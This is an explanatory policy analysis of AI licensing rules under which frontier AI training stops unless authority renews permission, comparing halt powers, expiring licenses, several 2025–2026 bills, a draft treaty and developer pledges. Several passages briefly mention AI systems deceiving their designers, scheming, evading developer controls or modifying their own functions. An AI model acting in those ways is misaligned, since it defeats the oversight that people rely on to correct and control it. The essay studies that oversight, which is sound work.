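# Default-off permission for frontier AI: rules under which development stops unless it is reauthorized

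## What a default-off permission is

A default-off permission is a legal rule that makes an activity unlawful without a current authorization from an authority, and each authorization expires unless the authority renews it. A driving license that expires after ten years is a familiar example. In AI policy, the rule would apply to training the most capable models. A developer could train them only while it held a valid license, and would have to stop if the license was not renewed. Most proposals for halting dangerous AI development instead give a government the power to order a stop, so development continues until the government uses that power.

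### Frontier AI, training runs and fast takeoff

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of training them. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) reserve the term for highly capable foundation models (models that learn from broad data and adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They say "could" because many of the precautions they propose have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. They also concede that the definition is too loose for a regulation. *Certified Safe* (2024), a licensing blueprint that borrows heavily from aircraft certification, requires a developer to get approval if it plans to use more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train a model. A threshold like this is crude, but a developer can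 work out before training whether it needs approval.

A training run is the computation that produces such a model. According to Smith (2024) in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, the model begins as random numbers in a cluster of thousands of specialized chips and acquires its abilities by processing enormous amounts of data. A frontier run typically lasts several months. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints, intermediate copies of the model that it can test and from which it can resume after an interruption. The finished product is a file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone who obtains a copy has in effect obtained the model.

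A fast takeoff is a hypothetical period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months, weeks or even less. In the usual account, AI systems take over the research that produces their successors, so each generation arrives faster than the last. Some writers prefer the older phrase "intelligence explosion". Nobody knows whether it will happen, but the possibility is no longer a fringe concern. The academic pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with, among others, Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark, who are from the leading developers OpenAI and Anthropic respectively.

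If progress were that fast, a government that relied on orders would have to notice the change, agree on what it meant and get the machines switched off, perhaps within weeks. Smith thinks speed may matter more than any other attribute of an AI regulator. Some of the doubts are legal. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Representative Lori Trahan's complaint that no US federal agency clearly has the authority to intervene when something goes wrong. Her colleague Ted Lieu has proposed a federal shutdown power. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), a Hungarian news report on his bill, says he described how the Commerce Department had to make awkward use of an export law to temporarily hold up the release of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because of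 their hacking abilities. The department was able to delay the models, but it used a law that Congress had written for another purpose.

### The four stages of a halt

The time between the moment a danger arises and the moment the work stops is the sum of four delays:

time to halt = detection + deliberation + order + compliance

Detection lasts from when a dangerous capability or behavior appears until someone who can act on it notices. This can take a long time because, as Anderljung and colleagues stress, dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go unseen. *Certified Safe* tries to shorten this stage by having developers predict a model's test scores at each checkpoint, with a tolerance range, so that a surprising result stands out during training.

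Deliberation begins when evidence of danger is noticed and ends when the authority issues its decision to stop. Officials have to settle whether the evidence is real, whether the danger outweighs the harm from stopping, and who will take the blame if they are wrong. The length of this stage is the deliberation delay, which advocates of default-off rules want to eliminate more than any other delay.

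The order stage turns the decision into a command that binds the developer. Someone has to find a legal basis for the order, draft it, serve it, and defend it if the developer asks a court to suspend it. Lieu's complaint about the export law concerns this stage.

The compliance stage begins when the developer is served with the order and ends when the chips stop. Saving a checkpoint and ending a training run can take minutes, but if a developer secretly keeps training, this stage can continue indefinitely.

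A halt power is the legal authority to order a stop where development is otherwise free to continue. Under a halt power, all four delays come after the danger, in sequence. An expiry date changes the middle of that sequence because the authority in effect orders the stop in advance, when it grants the license. If officials are still arguing when the license expires, development stops anyway. Detection and compliance take as long as they would under a halt power. The gain also disappears under routine renewal, in which the authority renews the license out of habit despite a danger that should have prevented it, because officials missed the danger or did not act on it.

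### The silence test

A rule is default-off if an activity may not continue when the authority does nothing, and default-on if the activity may continue. A rule's name is a poor guide to which kind it is, because legislators can use the words "license", "approval" or "moratorium" for rules with quite different consequences when nobody acts.

The effect of an authority's silence can change during the life of a single permission. Suppose a license is valid for 90 days. Before the authority grants it, silence means no training. On day 10, silence means training continues, as it would under a default-on rule, and the authority would need a separate halt power to stop it. On day 90, when the license expires, silence again means no training. An expiring license therefore stops work through silence only on dates known in advance, and how useful this is depends on the length of the term. A thirty-year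 license would technically be default-off, but for any training run now planned, it would work like a one-time approval.

Any permission rule has five parts, which a drafter can vary separately:

- The activity covered. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a study of chips that can enforce rules on their own use, distinguishes a license for a general class of activity, such as very large training runs, from approval of one specific run.
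- Who authorizes. This may be an agency, a board, a legislature, or several governments together. The more signatures a renewal needs, the more ways there are for silence to come about.
- The criterion, meaning what the applicant has to show. A common proposal is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system or training run is acceptably safe. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares it with what operators of nuclear power plants already have to submit.
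- The term, or the length of time for which a license is valid. Drafters can also measure it in computation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chips with a fixed budget of operations, after which the owner needs a fresh authorization, and the authority can refuse one if current risks are too high.
- The effect of silence, both on a first application and on a renewal. Proposals often leave this part out, and it is the one that decides whether a rule is default-off.

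Outsiders cannot apply the test when a government does not publish its rule. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the Trump administration's licensing of AI models as "de facto". The framework behind that licensing was still unpublished in October 2026, and it was unclear, among other things, which models it covered.

### Arrangements that look alike

A one-time approval is the easiest rule to mistake for a default-off permission. Under the blueprint in *Certified Safe*, a developer may not begin a large training run until a regulator, envisaged as a new federal agency, grants a Training Authorization. The application must describe the model, the timetable, the expected capabilities and the safety and security measures. If the regulator does not act, the run cannot start. Once authorized, the developer is free to train, though a board overseeing the project may force a pause,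 for instance if the model already matches the best existing systems a third of the way through and looks set to improve much further. This is a halt power, so training continues while the board deliberates. The authorization does not expire; it includes an approved timeline and a total for the computation, but missing a deadline could only delay final certification. Deployment after training needs another approval. The scheme is therefore default-off at each approval and default-on in between, including during the months of training. Some bills, such as the MONITOR Act described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), require approval at a later point, before release.

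Deemed approval treats an authority's silence after a deadline as consent. A well-known example is Article 13(4) of the European Union's Services Directive, *Directive 2006/123/EC* (2006). National authorities must set a reasonable period for their answer and publish it in advance. The period starts only when the applicant has submitted all the documents, and the authority may extend it once, with reasons, if the matter is complex. If the authority misses the deadline, the applicant is authorized. An office too overworked to answer any applications therefore ends up approving all of them, even though businesses might call the system strict because they need permission before they can begin.

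The same article lets member states choose a different arrangement where an overriding reason of public interest justifies it. Under Article 11(1), an authorization should normally have no time limit, but a state can justify one on public-interest grounds. The directive's general rules therefore discourage both halves of a default-off permission but allow each as an exception. Article 9(1)(c), which is more interesting for AI, lets a state require permission at all only if no milder measure would work, in particular because an inspection after the event would come too late to be effective. People who want approval before training make much the same argument.

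A moratorium until a legislature acts forbids an activity until lawmakers have passed rules for it. Common Dreams' recent opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* proposes one for a related activity. It would postpone AI companies' sales of shares until Congress has enacted licensing, independent safety evaluation, liability and financial backstops. A moratorium on training would be default-off without any renewals. A training run would remain unlawful even if nobody had judged it dangerous, and the ban would stay in place indefinitely if the legislature could not agree on anything. If the ban had an end date, however, it would eventually lapse without legislative action.

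That last variant is a rule sunset, an expiry date on a law or regulation rather than on a license. Sunsets are common in American legislation. According to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026), a law that President Trump signed on September 2, 2026 extended until December 11 the Environmental Protection Agency's authority to charge certain fees to chemical companies. If Congress does not renew the authority by then, the agency loses it.

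| Arrangement | If the authority is silent before any decision | If the authority is silent later | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt power | Training is lawful | Training stays lawful | Default-on |
| Expiring license | Training is unlawful | Lawful until the term ends, then unlawful | Default-off, again at every expiry |
| One-time approval before training | Training is unlawful | Training stays lawful once approved | Default-off at the start, default-on afterwards |
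| Deemed approval | Unlawful until the deadline, then lawful | Training stays lawful | Default-on after a wait |
| Moratorium until a legislature acts | Training is unlawful | Training stays unlawful | Default-off with no end date |
| Rule sunset | The rule's restrictions apply | The restrictions end on the expiry date | Silence deregulates |

### A sunset that ended a safeguard

Laws can expire as well as licenses, and letting a law expire can increase risk, as the recent history of American chemical plants shows. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) to keep terrorists away from dangerous chemicals. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the program. By 2023 it had designated about 3,200 of some 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by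 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Those facilities had to write a security plan, meet 18 performance standards, admit inspectors and have people with access to sensitive areas vetted for terrorist ties.

The program's legal authority had an expiry date. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) records that the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 in July 2023 to extend it by two years. Two days before the deadline, Senator Rand Paul, who wanted to attach a measure against duplicate federal programs, blocked the bill with an objection. Senators then left for their recess, and the authority lapsed. In *Chemical industry scrambles amid lapse of anti-terrorism program* (2023), Axios expected Congress to fix the lapse that September. Three years later, GAO still described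 the program as discontinued.

Because Congress did not renew the program, from July 28, 2023 companies could lawfully keep holding the chemicals without guarding them as the program had required. CISA's *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* states that the agency can no longer inspect facilities under the program or require them to carry out their security plans. When the authority ended, CISA had been continuously vetting about 500,000 people. Site owners now decide for themselves what security they need, but they cannot replace the watchlist check because only the government holds the list.

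The lapse stopped CISA's inspections and vetting, but how much harm followed is unknown. Murray (2023), the CISA official in charge of chemical security, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* four months into the lapse that the agency was no longer doing 160 inspections a month, more than a third of which had been finding security gaps, or checking about 9,000 names a month. She also argues that the agency would probably have caught a suspected terrorist in those four months, but her own figures make that doubtful. The vetting program had found somewhat more than 10 people with possible ties since it began, which GAO dates to 2015, or about one every nine months or slightly more often. Paul told Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* that "nobody will notice" the end of the standards, and an earlier GAO review did find some duplicate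 requirements in six of the eight other federal programs it examined. As of June 2026, CISA had not assessed the effects of the lapse.

A licensing law can itself expire. Suppose Congress passed a statute that required licenses for frontier training and expired after five years. If Congress failed to renew it, developers would no longer need a license, and one whose application the agency had just refused could start training immediately. A drafter who wants training to stop unless it is reauthorized therefore has to put the expiry date on the licenses, not the statute.

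The CFATS vote also shows that a permission can lapse for reasons unrelated to danger. One senator's objection over duplicate programs blocked a renewal that the House had passed almost unanimously. If renewing each AI license took an act of Congress, a similar objection could stop a training run that everyone considered safe. Someone who fears a fast takeoff above all may accept that risk, but it is a reason to assign renewals to a body that can reach a decision.

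### What a lapse stops

A license lapses when it ends because nobody renewed it, and the activity it covered then has to stop. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers requiring separate permission for training a model, releasing its weights, and offering access through a programming interface, which lets outside customers use a model that stays on the developer's computers. Smith points out that a regime could use one license for everything or several for different stages. In his example, Microsoft would hold a license for its data centers, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. With several licenses, one can lapse while the others remain valid.

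The mildest version of a lapse forbids only new training runs, so the developer loses no work in progress. But since a frontier run takes months, a model already in training when the license ends could be finished long afterwards, and it may be the model that caused the alarm.

A lapse that also covers continued training stops a model that is already being trained. This is harder on the developer, whose chips sit idle in the middle of an expensive project, but checkpoints limit the loss because they let the developer later resume roughly where it stopped.

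Another activity that a permission can cover is internal use of a finished model, in which a developer's own staff, or other AI systems it runs, use the model without offering it to anyone outside. For those who worry about a fast takeoff, this is probably the most important activity to cover, since a company can automate its research without having any customers. It is also difficult to police. *Certified Safe* argues that outsiders can easily spot the spending behind a very large training run, and counts unsanctioned internal deployment among the major challenges for any approval scheme. A license that covered only training and public release would leave out the activity where the risk of takeoff is greatest.

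Public service is the most visible of the four. If the lapse covers it, the developer has to cut off people and businesses that rely on the model, which gives the authority a strong reason to renew. A lapse cannot affect weights a developer has already published. Smith mentions Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download and modify.

Under all of these versions, the weights still exist after the license lapses. A stored model is still worth stealing, and a developer that has just lost its license may have less money and less reason to protect it. The duty to guard the weights should therefore outlast the license. Otherwise a lapse would stop development but also end a safeguard, much as the expiry of CFATS ended federal security requirements for chemical facilities.

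### A license that lapses mid-run

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations over 120 days, at a steady 2.5 × 10²⁴ a day. Its license covers only training and has a term of 90 days from the start of the run. On day 60 the developer files a complete application for renewal. On day 75 a checkpoint does far better on tests of hacking ability than the developer had predicted. Some of the authority's experts think the results show a serious danger, while others think the tests were badly designed. They still disagree when day 90 ends.

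On day 91 training is unlawful. The run has used 2.25 × 10²⁶ operations, three quarters of the planned total. If the developer obeys, it saves a checkpoint and stops within minutes. Nobody has drafted an order or looked for a statute to base it on. The deliberation delay is already 15 days long, and it can grow without any further training. But a license that covers only training does not restrict use, so the company's engineers may start using the partly trained model, including its hacking ability, that same afternoon. If the license had also covered internal use, the checkpoint would have had to stay in storage.

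If the authority renews the license at the end of day 100, the developer resumes from the checkpoint and finishes on day 130, ten days late. If the authority refuses, the model stays as it is. If the license were limited to 2.25 × 10²⁶ operations instead of 90 days, a developer that doubled its chips would reach the alarming checkpoint on day 38 instead of day 75, and the limit about a week later, on day 45.

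The outcome changes if the law gives silence a different effect. If the authority has only a halt power, or gave a one-time approval at the start, the run continues on day 91 and finishes on day 120 unless the experts settle their argument first. If the law deems an application approved after 30 days without an answer, the developer's day 60 application succeeds on day 90. To stop the run, the authority must then revoke a license it never decided to grant. Many licensing systems also keep an expired license in force while a renewal application is undecided, a rule called continuation pending review. Under that rule, the developer may keep training after its license expires on day 90, for as long as the experts disagree.

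## Proposals for frontier AI, read by what happens if nobody acts

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it in the House a day later. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the bill numbers as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, and both versions are in committee. The bill would permanently ban one kind of AI and pause work on a much larger group of systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is ready to regulate them.

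Under the permanent ban there is no permission to grant or renew. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system also qualifies if an easy modification would bring it to human level. The sponsors' press release, available in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence more narrowly, as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Some models already on sale arguably match people across a broad range of tasks, so whether the ban covers them could depend on which definition applies.

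The bill also bans systems with what it calls superintelligence precursor characteristics. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions. In the press release, Casar adds AI that develops new AI in place of humans, which most accounts of a fast takeoff rely on.

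Unlike a compute threshold, a ban on a capability lets training continue if nobody checks for the capability. A developer may not know whether its model will deceive people until someone tests it, and perhaps not even then. The ban removes the need to deliberate about whether a deceptive model is acceptable, but detecting deception takes as long as before.

The pause avoids this problem because it depends on scale. The Standard reports that it would generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a figure that the new department's secretary would adjust every year. This is a tenth of the threshold in *Certified Safe*. The training run in the earlier example, at 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day, would use that much in four days. While the pause lasted, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, and nobody could deploy one that was still unreleased. (Fine-tuning is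 additional training that adapts a finished model.)

The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. First, Congress would have to appropriate money for the department, the president would have to nominate a secretary, the Senate would have to confirm the nominee, and the department would have to hire people and write the rules. If any of them failed to act, training would remain unlawful, even if nobody involved thought that AI was dangerous. Government departments nearly always have vacancies, so if the staffing condition is read literally, the pause might never end.

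An administration that opposed the pause could also end it within months by setting up the department, filling its posts and issuing lenient rules that require little more than paperwork from developers. These steps would satisfy every formal condition without a finding that any particular model was safe. The sponsors want rules and review processes that ensure safe development, but the officials who write them would decide what that requires. The minimum content that Congress prescribes for the rules may therefore matter more than the length of the pause.

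Models already on the market could stay there. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and The Standard describes a deployment ban that applies only to unreleased models. But the ban on modification could block safety fixes. If a developer discovered that a released model could help criminals break into banks, retraining it to refuse would be a modification. Unless the bill makes an exception for repairs, the developer would have to withdraw the model, filter its answers with other software, or leave the flaw in place.

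If a company lets its own researchers use a model that is finished but not released, whether this counts as deployment depends on how the bill defines the word. Casar's remark about AI that develops new AI suggests that the sponsors want to stop at least the most worrying form of internal use.

### What the bill requires after the pause

Press accounts differ on what a developer would need once the department's rules were in place. The Associated Press story *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) mentions federal approval only for deployment. Roll Call reports that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes an authorization to develop or distribute a model, as well as approval to deploy it.

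The disagreement matters when the department doesn't respond to a developer's plan for a training run. The run can begin if the developer only has to submit the plan, but not if the developer needs authorization. Roll Call's wording fits either arrangement, although the word "final" suggests an earlier decision. Sanders and Casar's summary also suggests control before training, since it calls for model review processes covering both development and deployment, but those reviews would not necessarily require developers to get permission.

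Their summary doesn't specify how long an authorization lasts, and neither do the three press accounts. If authorizations don't expire, the bill is default-off during the pause and, if Tom's Guide is right, afterward until each developer receives its authorization. It is then default-on, because an approved developer could continue until the department took action against it.

Tom's Guide reports that, for that purpose, the department could order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled, and that companies could lose their authorization to operate. Enforcement, unlike a lapse, requires officials to discover a violation, decide that it is serious enough and defend the decision. To make the authorizations default-off throughout, Congress would have to give each one an end date and specify that a pending renewal application does not keep it in force.

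The penalties mainly affect whether developers comply. Individuals who recklessly breach certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and The Standard also mentions a ten-year ban from the AI industry. The sponsors want companies to face what they call the corporate death penalty, which usually means dissolving the company. They compare the prison terms with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. During the pause, these penalties would apply without a prior order to stop because the training itself would be unlawful, though prosecutors would still have to find out that it had happened.

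### A moratorium that only Congress can lift

Six months earlier, Sanders had proposed a different halt, which he announced in March with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. His bill S. 4214, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress enacts legislation to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Under the clause quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, that legislation would have to be comprehensive and expressly terminate the moratorium.

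The clause sets two conditions, so if Congress passed a large AI safety law in 2028 that did not mention the moratorium, construction would remain unlawful. No agency could lift the moratorium, even if its experts were satisfied. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act lets a department end the pause by completing its assigned work, whereas only Congress can end the moratorium, and it could fail to agree for many reasons other than safety.

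The moratorium has no fixed length, and developers cannot apply for an exception, even with an unusually good safety record. People who distrust any licensing agency may see the lack of exceptions as an advantage, because developers could not wear down an official with repeated applications.

The bill is a weak way to stop a fast takeoff, however, because it covers only buildings and equipment. A developer with a data center full of chips could keep training there and use the resulting models to design better ones. The moratorium would limit growth in computing power over the following years, which might slow a takeoff that needed far more hardware, but it would do little about one that began with better software on existing machines. Under the silence test, S. 4214 makes construction default-off but leaves training default-on.

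### Licensing designs

*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes three licenses. A developer needs a training license before it trains a model above a compute threshold. The operator of a large data center needs a compute license, which requires it to identify customers and keep track of chips. An application license covers uses of an approved model that would substantially extend its capabilities. Each activity is unlawful until its license is granted, so it stays unlawful if the regulator does not act.

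The division changes where a lapse would take effect. Suppose a developer's training license is valid until December, but the data center it rents has a compute license that expires in October. If nobody renews the compute license, the run stops in October. An authority could therefore halt training even if the developer's own license was still valid. But the data center probably also serves banks, hospitals and other customers unconnected to frontier AI, so the authority would be under heavy pressure to renew, more than if the lapse affected only one training run.

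The application license addresses the problem that a model can become much more capable after training, for instance when its developer connects it to tools or lets thousands of copies work together. The approval to train, given months earlier, was based on less information. A separate license for major extensions makes the developer ask again when the facts have changed, which is also one purpose of a short license term. But somebody has to decide when a change is large enough to need a license, and in practice the developer would usually make that judgment first.

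A 2024 U.S. Senate bill would also put models and computing under one regulator, an AI Safety Review Office overseeing frontier models, certain integrated circuits, and infrastructure-as-a-service (rented computing power). This would make it easier to match a training plan with the machines that will carry it out. But if the office were overworked, it could delay every application or let them all through by default, depending on how the law treats unanswered applications.

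In Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe*, the aircraft-style blueprint, the Training Authorization has no renewal date, but its limit on total computation works partly like an expiry date. A developer that wants to exceed the limit needs a new decision from the regulator, and if the regulator does nothing, the developer must stay within it. A dangerous capability that appears within the limit does not trigger a new decision.

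Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes steps by which governments could come to control training runs before they start. The first is a notification rule, under which a developer tells the government about a large training run and may then proceed. President Biden's 2023 executive order required this notice for training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Belfield's next steps include risk assessments, preapproval of training runs, reports on how data centers are used, and a further check before release.

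Moving from notification to preapproval changes what happens when the government fails to read a developer's form, even if the developer sends the same form and test results to the same office. If the government loses the file, the run is allowed under notification but blocked under preapproval, and the developer will call to ask about it. This gives the office a practical incentive to deal with applications, although it may also tempt officials to approve them just to clear the queue. Preapproval is still a one-time decision unless it has an end date, so Belfield's path makes the start of a run default-off but would need one more step to make permission for the whole run default-off.

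### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for over two decades, goes further than these licensing designs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence. They would also track AI chips and check how people use them, because neither country could be expected to trust the other.

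The halt would have no set end date and would last until AI development could proceed without catastrophic risks. If scientists disagreed for thirty years about whether this condition had been met, large training runs would remain prohibited throughout. There would be no licenses, so a member state could not get permission for a model above the limit even with a good safety case. Existing, safe uses of AI could continue.

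If nobody acted, such a treaty would keep the halt in place for the states that stayed in it, but a government that never joined or that withdrew would be bound only by its own law. Someone would also have to detect any breach, so much of the proposal deals with verification.

A time limit on the treaty itself would have the same flaw as the expiry date on the American chemical program. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. If an AI treaty had a similar term and its members could not agree to extend it, the prohibition would lapse, presumably when relations between them were bad.

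### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, put evaluation before licensing. Their bill S. 2938, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program under the Secretary of Energy. It defines superintelligence as AI that has every characteristic on a list, or could easily be modified to have them all. Sanders and Casar's summary contains nearly the same phrase about modification, but under its definition either human-level performance or the ability to disempower humanity is enough, so it covers more systems.

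Section 4 of the U.S. Senate text requires every covered developer to participate in the program. A developer that refused could not lawfully deploy an advanced system. The bill defines what evaluators would look for, including scheming behavior, in which an AI system deceives its designers or operators, and loss-of-control scenarios.

Participating is easier than getting approval, however. If a developer hands over its model and the program's scientists disagree about an alarming test, the developer has still done what Section 4 requires. It can continue training without a favorable verdict, even if the program never reaches a conclusion. The bill is default-off only in that it makes cooperation a condition of deployment, and it is default-on for a developer that cooperates.

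The bill could lead to stricter rules, because the program would have to produce a detailed recommendation to Congress for permanent oversight within 360 days. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a favorable analysis, notes that the recommendation may include licensing, certification or a new agency, and that the bill even raises the possibility of nationalization. MIRI expects the deadline to push Congress into acting. But the deadline applies only to the recommendation, and if Congress did not act on it, no new licensing requirement would take effect.

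An end date on the evaluation program would further weaken developers' duty to participate, because they would have nothing to participate in once the program closed. Congress could avoid this by keeping deployment unlawful when evaluation is unavailable, but that would turn a testing bill into something close to a moratorium.

### Bills under which development continues

Current federal policy favors rules that leave development lawful. According to The Standard, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released, although it includes national security measures. Several current proposals also leave development lawful but add powers to inspect developers or to intervene.

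One proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives to provide federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier AI. Its full name refers to risk oversight, transparency, independent evaluation and reporting. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the act would cover foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for substantial later modifications. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would be covered if its developer used another 2 × 10²⁵ to modify it substantially.

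A company becomes a frontier developer under the act when it has trained such a model or begun to train one. This definition implies that a company can start training without permission, whereas a licensing law would require it to deal with the authority first. If the government does nothing after training starts, training continues, and there is no permission to expire.

Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also in the House, concerns the power to order a shutdown. Under a law of this kind, work continues until an official uses that power. The act also relies on officials to keep its scope up to date, since the responsible secretary would have to revise its definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days of enactment and then every year. The secretary would weigh the cost to small businesses against the need to cover companies that could advance AI capabilities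 relevant to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

If the secretary misses a year, the old definitions presumably remain in force. The shutdown power might then not cover a new kind of developer when that developer became dangerous. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has a related problem with its annual threshold. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If nobody lowers the threshold, the models below it will become more capable each year, even if the rule is strict about unlicensed training.

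Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed a draft in October 2026 that would limit the power to halt models much more tightly. According to *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, a report by the Iranian news agency Mehr News that relays Reuters, the government could stop the release or use of a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from biological weapons, a cyberattack, or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

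Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to stop the model, because the draft gives no agency or official the authority to suspend development, deployment or internal use. The department had acted on its own in June 2026, when it used export controls to hold up Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic told Reuters that the draft reflects proposals it had published earlier in the year.

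The draft does more about detection. Developers would have to test their models, disclose the results and admit independent evaluators at regular intervals. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the findings, but an evaluator that hopes for another contract may still prefer not to alarm its client. Evaluators that found an imminent danger would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the evaluation.

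The 72 hours start when the evaluation ends, which may be well after the danger is discovered. In the earlier example, an alarming checkpoint appears on day 75 of a 120-day run. If evaluators confirm the danger on day 76 but don't complete their work until day 85, their report is due on day 88. The developer keeps training while the department decides what to do and a judge considers whether the danger is imminent. If the experts still disagree on day 120, the developer will have finished training the model. Under a 90-day license, the run would have stopped on day 90 because the disagreement was unresolved.

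It is also doubtful that the power would cover training runs, since Mehr News describes it as a power over release and use. A fast takeoff also fits the conditions badly because a model that automated its developer's research, with the developer's full consent, would not be evading anyone's controls. It might be the most consequential system ever built and still not present an imminent risk of any of the specified kinds. Once its successors did present such a risk, a judge might have very little time to act.

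There is a reasonable case for involving a judge. A president could use a shutdown power to punish a company for its politics or to favor a competitor, and requiring evidence makes that harder. High thresholds also protect developers from being stopped over a badly designed test. But the government then has the burden of proof when everyone knows least about the model, whereas a licensing system puts that burden on the developer. If neither side can prove its case, the model can run under Anthropic's draft but not under a license that has expired.

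| Text | What it covers | Who decides | Term of permission | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, during the pause | Training and modification from 10²⁵ operations; new deployment | New federal department | No permission available | The halt continues |
| The same bill, after the pause | Deployment, and perhaps training | The same department | None stated in the sponsors' summary | Approved work continues |
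| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Construction and upgrading of new AI data centers | Congress | No permission available | The halt continues |
| *Certified Safe* | Training and deployment, with separate approvals | Federal regulator | No renewal date | No start without approval; approved training continues |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large-scale training and dangerous research | Member states | No permission above the limit | The halt continues |
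| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Participation in federal evaluation | Energy Department program | No license | Cooperating developers continue |
| FRONTIER Act | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Federal government | No license | Training continues |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies and technology defined by rule | Federal government | No license | Work continues |
| Anthropic's draft | Release and use of the most powerful models | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | No license | Work continues |

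### What developers have promised

Companies have also written stopping rules for themselves. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, lists several. In 2023 Anthropic pledged to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the technology outpaced its safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development in comparable circumstances, and Meta wrote that it would stop development. The senator's office says none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to follow through.

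Anthropic's pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for more capable models. In principle this was default-off. If the company's security team did not finish the required protections, the next stage of scaling had to wait, even if no executive had decided that the model was dangerous. But no outside authority had to renew permission. Anthropic wrote the condition, judged whether it had met it, and could change the policy.

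In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate, in version 3.0 of the policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It would therefore continue development in a close race, which is when a company is most likely to neglect its safeguards. In September 2026, Sanders's office quoted the 2023 pledge as a promise the bill would hold Anthropic to, without mentioning that the company had withdrawn it.

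The change also shows why a voluntary rule is hard to keep default-off. A developer that stops alone loses its position, and stopping may not make the world safer if a less careful company takes the lead. Anthropic's revised condition reflects that problem. A license required of every developer would remove much of it, because a company whose license lapsed would have domestic competitors subject to the same rule.

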